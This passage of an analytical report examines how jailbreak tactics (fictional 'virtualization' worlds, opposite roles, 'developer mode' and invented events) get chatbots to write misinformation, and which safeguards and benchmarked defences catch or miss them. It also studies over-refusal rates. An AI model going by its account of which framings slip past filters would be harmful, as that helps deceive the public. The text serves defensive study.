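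OpenAI's filter did far better against the most effective prompt, but it was probably reacting to the language that the prompt made the model use, not to the subject. On health questions, it cut that prompt's success rate by 83.3 percentage points, yet it blocked none of the answers to the same questions asked without the prompt. On fraud, the topic that included disinformation, it cut the average prompt's success rate by only 4.9 points, compared with 14.8 for hate speech and 19.2 for physical harm, perhaps because fraudulent messages tend to be polite.

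### What each kind of safeguard can catch

A developer can try to recognize known jailbreak prompts, train the model to judge the request beneath the frame, have the model rank the developer's instructions above the user's, or check the finished answer. These safeguards have different strengths against the three tactics:

| Safeguard | Virtualization | Opposite roles | Knowledge-cutoff references |
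|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing known prompts | Catches copies but misses newly written worlds | Catches copies but misses new roles | Catches copied "developer mode" prompts but misses newly invented events |
| Judging the request beneath the frame | Works if the request is clearly for something false or harmful | Fails if the question is innocent | Fails if the request is ordinary apart from the invented event |
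| Ranking instructions | Stops a world from cancelling the rules | Stops a role from claiming exemption from the rules | Stops an invented permission but not an invented event |
| Checking the answer | Can catch a false report that could circulate on its own | Can compare the second answer with the first | Needs current information from outside the model |

Filtering out known prompts works best when people copy them. The Virtualization prompts of 2023 were so alike that a filter that recognized one would probably have caught most of the others. But the novices in Yu and colleagues' experiment wrote their own versions, which had little text in common. A single sentence saying that an article is for a novel is also hard to filter, because it contains almost nothing distinctive and plenty of novelists would write the same sentence.

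To judge the underlying request, a model has to ignore the story and consider what the user would get. This should work well when the user asks for a realistic report, set in an imaginary world, that a real bank has collapsed. It works less well when the user gives the model an opposing role, because the question itself may be innocent. It also works less well when the user invents an event, such as a new survey of Ben Nevis, because ignoring the survey leaves only a request for a news report about Britain's highest mountain.

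Ranking instructions by who gave them deals with invented permissions, since a user who announces a new mode still has only a user's authority. But it doesn't stop the false survey of Ben Nevis, which doesn't conflict with any developer instruction. Ranking can even make matters worse if the developer wants false answers, as in Modi, Menz and colleagues' test of malicious standing instructions. A model that always obeyed developers over users would be easier to turn against its users, unless a higher-ranking rule forbade the deception.

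The remaining safeguard, checking the answer, is much harder to apply to false claims than to weapons instructions, although it seems the most natural one for misinformation because it examines the text people might read. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous regardless of who asks for them or what is happening in the world. But the sentence "The bank has suspended withdrawals" is useful news if true and could start a panic if false, and the wording doesn't show which it is.

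A filter that sees only the words must treat both cases alike. If a share $\pi$ of the reports with a given wording are true, then the filter's error rate on them is at least

$$\min(\pi,\,1-\pi).$$

If 90% of such reports are true, a filter that passes them all is wrong about 10% of them, and one that blocks them all is wrong about 90%. More training on the text alone can't bring the error rate below 10%. Style can sometimes reveal a falsehood, but the classifiers that Hussain and colleagues trained to detect misinformation may have learned mainly to recognize machine-written text.

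The checker has to compare the answer with a reference. For an old myth, the model's own knowledge may be enough. For a two-role reply, the first answer can serve as the reference if it is correct and not a refusal. Recent events require a web search, which can turn up false reports or nothing.

Checking every statement would also produce many false alarms. If a checker wrongly disputes a share $f$ of true statements, and its mistakes are independent, it will dispute at least one statement in an accurate article with $k$ statements with probability

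$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

A checker that wrongly flags 2% of true statements would flag at least one statement in about a third of accurate articles with twenty statements. Blocking them all would reject too many accurate articles. Telling the user which claims the chatbot could not confirm would make more sense, although a user who wants to deceive people can delete that warning.

Training the model to judge the request looks like the best protection against well-known falsehoods. ChatGPT and Claude resisted every request in Modi, Alex and colleagues' test, but that test covered established health myths, about which a model has plenty of evidence. It can't show how the same chatbots would handle an invented event from last week, which they would need to check against outside sources before writing.

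### Shared prompts against nine models

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 attacks on nine models and then tested eight defences. Chouldechova and colleagues later criticized this evaluation for including many harmless requests. Three of the attacks were the shared prompts with the most votes on JailbreakChat. One of them, AIM, casts the model as Niccolò Machiavelli in a hypothetical story, so it resembles virtualization. The other two, Devmoderanti and Devmode v2, are variants of "developer mode".

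| Model | Plain requests | AIM | Devmoderanti | Devmode v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 52% | 99% | 91% | 89% |
| GPT-3.5 | 44% | 99% | 73% | 53% |
| GPT-4 | 38% | 62% | 8% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 100% | 56% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 | 39% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all nine models | 42% | 62% | 43% | 43% |

On average, the two developer-mode prompts did not do meaningfully better than plain requests. But AIM succeeded on every question with DeepSeek-V3, the newest model tested. JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023, so the prompt was at least a year and a half older than the model. An old prompt can evidently still work on a new model if the developer hasn't prepared for it. Chu and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks were not a high priority for some developers.

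Llama 3.1 behaved like the November version of GPT-3.5. It answered 39% of the plain requests and none of the requests placed inside a shared prompt. Chu and colleagues think Meta may have trained its models to reject such prompts whatever question they contain. Many of the questions were harmless, so some of these refusals were probably unnecessary.

Unlike the test by Shen and colleagues, this one had a separate category for disinformation, which covered false information meant to manipulate public opinion, defraud people or misrepresent facts. The models complied with 8% of these requests when asked plainly and 49% under attack. Average compliance under attack ranged from 15% for Llama 3.1 to 72% for GPT-3.5. Because the baseline was low, the attacks must account for most of the increase. In the political activities category, compliance instead fell under attack, from 86% to 70%.

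The 49% figure combines all the attacks, most of which were automated methods rather than prompts from forums, and the category had only ten questions. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that models may respond differently to misinformation on different topics and leave this to future research. Their judge model checked whether an answer gave the user what they had asked for. That is most of what matters to someone who wants a false story, but the score doesn't measure whether anyone would believe the story.

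### Eight defences, and what the test left out

The next table shows the success rates of the three shared prompts, averaged over the nine models, with six of the eight defences and with all eight combined.

| Defence | AIM | Devmoderanti | Devmode v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 43% | 43% |
| Perplexity filter | 62% | 43% | 43% |
| OpenAI moderation | 61% | 42% | 42% |
| Self-Reminder | 54% | 38% | 39% |
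| Llama Guard 3 | 33% | 6% | 15% |
| Erase-and-check | 3% | 4% | 0% |
| Prompt-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All eight combined | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A perplexity filter looks for text that a language model finds improbable. For a prompt of $N$ tokens $t_1,\dots,t_N$, perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right).$$

If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Random-looking strings have very high perplexity, and the filter caught many attacks that use them. The shared prompts are written in ordinary English, so the filter missed them completely.

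Self-Reminder, which adds an instruction to behave responsibly, had little effect. Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, sorts messages by type of harm. Erase-and-check deletes parts of the prompt and examines what remains, so it can find a harmful request after removing the story around it. Of the eight defenses, it comes closest to judging the request apart from the story, and it stopped nearly all the shared prompts. It would have less to detect in an opposite-role prompt that asks an innocent question.

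Prompt-Guard, a small model from Meta for detecting jailbreaks, stopped all three prompts. They were the most popular on a public website, so Prompt-Guard's developers probably had access to them or to close copies. Chu and colleagues say it succeeded because such prompts resemble one another and differ from normal messages. Attacks that don't start from a known prompt were harder to stop, and four of them succeeded between 16% and 36% of the time against all eight defences together.

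The researchers didn't measure how often the defences block legitimate messages. They reported the success rate and the bypass rate, which is the share of jailbreak prompts that get past a filter. A filter that blocked every message would score zero, the best possible result, on both. A developer would therefore also need to know the false-alarm rate to judge Prompt-Guard or erase-and-check. A filter trained on jailbreaks may block ordinary role-play prompts, and erase-and-check has several chances to flag a legitimate message because it examines many versions of it.

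Chu and colleagues repeated the attacks every two weeks from January to August 2024. The shared prompts lost most of their effect on GPT-3.5 in mid-February, when OpenAI made the model's default name refer to a new version instead of the June 2023 one. Until then, developers who used the default name got the more vulnerable June version, even though the more resistant November version already existed. GPT-4 stayed on its June 2023 version throughout, and most attacks on it worked about as well in August as in January.

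Shared prompts keep working until someone changes the model or adds a filter. The developer of an open model can release a safer version but can't replace the copies people have already downloaded. Anyone still running a copy of Vicuna can keep using prompts from 2023, but probably has little need for them, because Vicuna answered half the questions without a jailbreak.

### What the 2026 models protect

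Jailbreaks remained a problem for the models of late 2025. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) lists them among the persistent weaknesses of advanced models. Developers have since reported large improvements, mostly on subjects other than misinformation.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as much more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The fixed set of jailbreak tests covers biological risks, violence and cybersecurity, but misinformation is not named as a subject. Attacker models, trained or instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, wrote the test prompts, so the results don't show how Astra would handle an old prompt from Reddit.

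*Path to Astra*, OpenAI's account of preparing the model for release, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap may exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI notes in the system card that earlier models do badly on its fixed tests partly because the prompts were designed to defeat them. To check that Astra hadn't merely learned to resist familiar attackers, OpenAI took half of the prompts in each test from an attacker it had not used in training. It ran the tests without the public product's filters, so users would face additional obstacles, at least on the subjects the filters cover.

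Astra also scored 99.99% on the system card's tests in which a user tries to override instructions from the system or developer. A made-up developer mode should therefore rarely work if the developer's instructions rule out what the user wants. The score is little evidence of how Astra handles invented events, because a false claim about the news doesn't override anyone's instructions.

Astra also made fewer mistakes than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. That helps people who want accurate answers, but it doesn't show that the model would refuse to write something false on request.

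Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) contains the most direct evidence on fictional frames. Anthropic's policy experts read the conversations in which the model had failed and found that, across several subjects, the failures were concentrated in requests presented as a mock-up, fiction or role play. The model was more willing to produce content then than when the user's harmful intent was clearer. The basic idea of virtualization still sometimes worked more than three years after Kang and colleagues described it. Failures were few, however, and without a system prompt Opus 5 gave a harmless response to 96.34% of harmful single-message requests.

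Anthropic did test Opus 5 on topics close to misinformation. The model failed less often than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in simulated conversations about election integrity, and it refused to run influence campaigns autonomously. A version without safeguards was well short of being able to run one. Managing a whole campaign is much harder than writing one false article, so this is weak evidence about the requests people make with shared prompts. In one case, the model refused to help with coordinated fake social media posts but explained its refusal in so much detail that the user could have learned how platforms detect them.

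The tests in which people and programs tried hard to break Opus 5's safeguards covered only cyberattacks. One outside company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 100 hours on them and completed one task, using a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely. A second company found nothing in 16 hours, and an automated attacker from a third failed with 150 attempts per task. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model's ability to attack computer networks and found that it could attack small, weakly defended ones.

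Anthropic rates a jailbreak's severity by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use and how easily an attacker can find it. Anthropic designed the scale for cyberattacks, but it also helps explain why false content gets less protection. A prompt on a public website is as easy to find and use as any jailbreak can be. But it adds little to the abilities of someone who wants a false article, because people can write one themselves and several chatbots have done so when asked directly.

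Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same model with different levels of protection, with extra safeguards on Fable 5.1 for high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. An earlier card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes Anthropic's cyber safeguards as extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. Neither claim is evidence of how well the models resist a request for a false story about a bank.

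### Wrongly refused requests

Anthropic publishes how often its models answer harmful requests and how often they refuse harmless ones, so readers can see how extra caution affects both rates. It sent each model harmful requests and harmless but sensitive ones in seven languages. It tested the models on their own through the developer interface (the API) and on its website Claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. The table gives the rates from the Opus 5 card.

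| Model | Helped with a harmful request: API | Claude.ai | Refused a harmless request: API | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 1.49% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.35% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.54% | 1.21% | 0.35% | 0.55% |

Every model was safer on Claude.ai than through the API, but also refused more harmless requests there. Sonnet 5 helped with the fewest harmful requests on Claude.ai and refused the most harmless ones. The system prompt may not explain the whole difference, because Opus 5 always reasons before answering on Claude.ai, while its API results include some runs without reasoning.

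On Opus 5, the move to Claude.ai prevented 2.20 harmful answers per 100 harmful requests and added 0.38 refusals per 100 harmless ones. If a share $q$ of sensitive requests is harmful, the two effects are equal in number when

$$2.20\,q=0.38\,(1-q),$$

which gives a $q$ of about 15%. If fewer sensitive requests than that are harmful, the extra caution causes more wrongful refusals than it prevents harmful answers. It may still be worthwhile, since one harmful answer can do far more damage than one unnecessary refusal. The balance is less favourable for false content of the Great Wall kind, where a mistake in either direction hardly matters.

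These refusal rates are low, but the harmless requests in the test were single messages on sensitive subjects, so the rates don't show how often the models refuse novelists, satirists or people checking a rumour. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports that its model handles harmful requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones, so a model can improve at both.

Specialized cyber safeguards have had a more visible drawback. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. With Opus 5, Anthropic loosened its filters to let people look for security flaws in source code, since programmers need to find flaws to fix them. A strict filter for false news would similarly hinder journalists and fact-checkers, who have to repeat a false claim to correct it.
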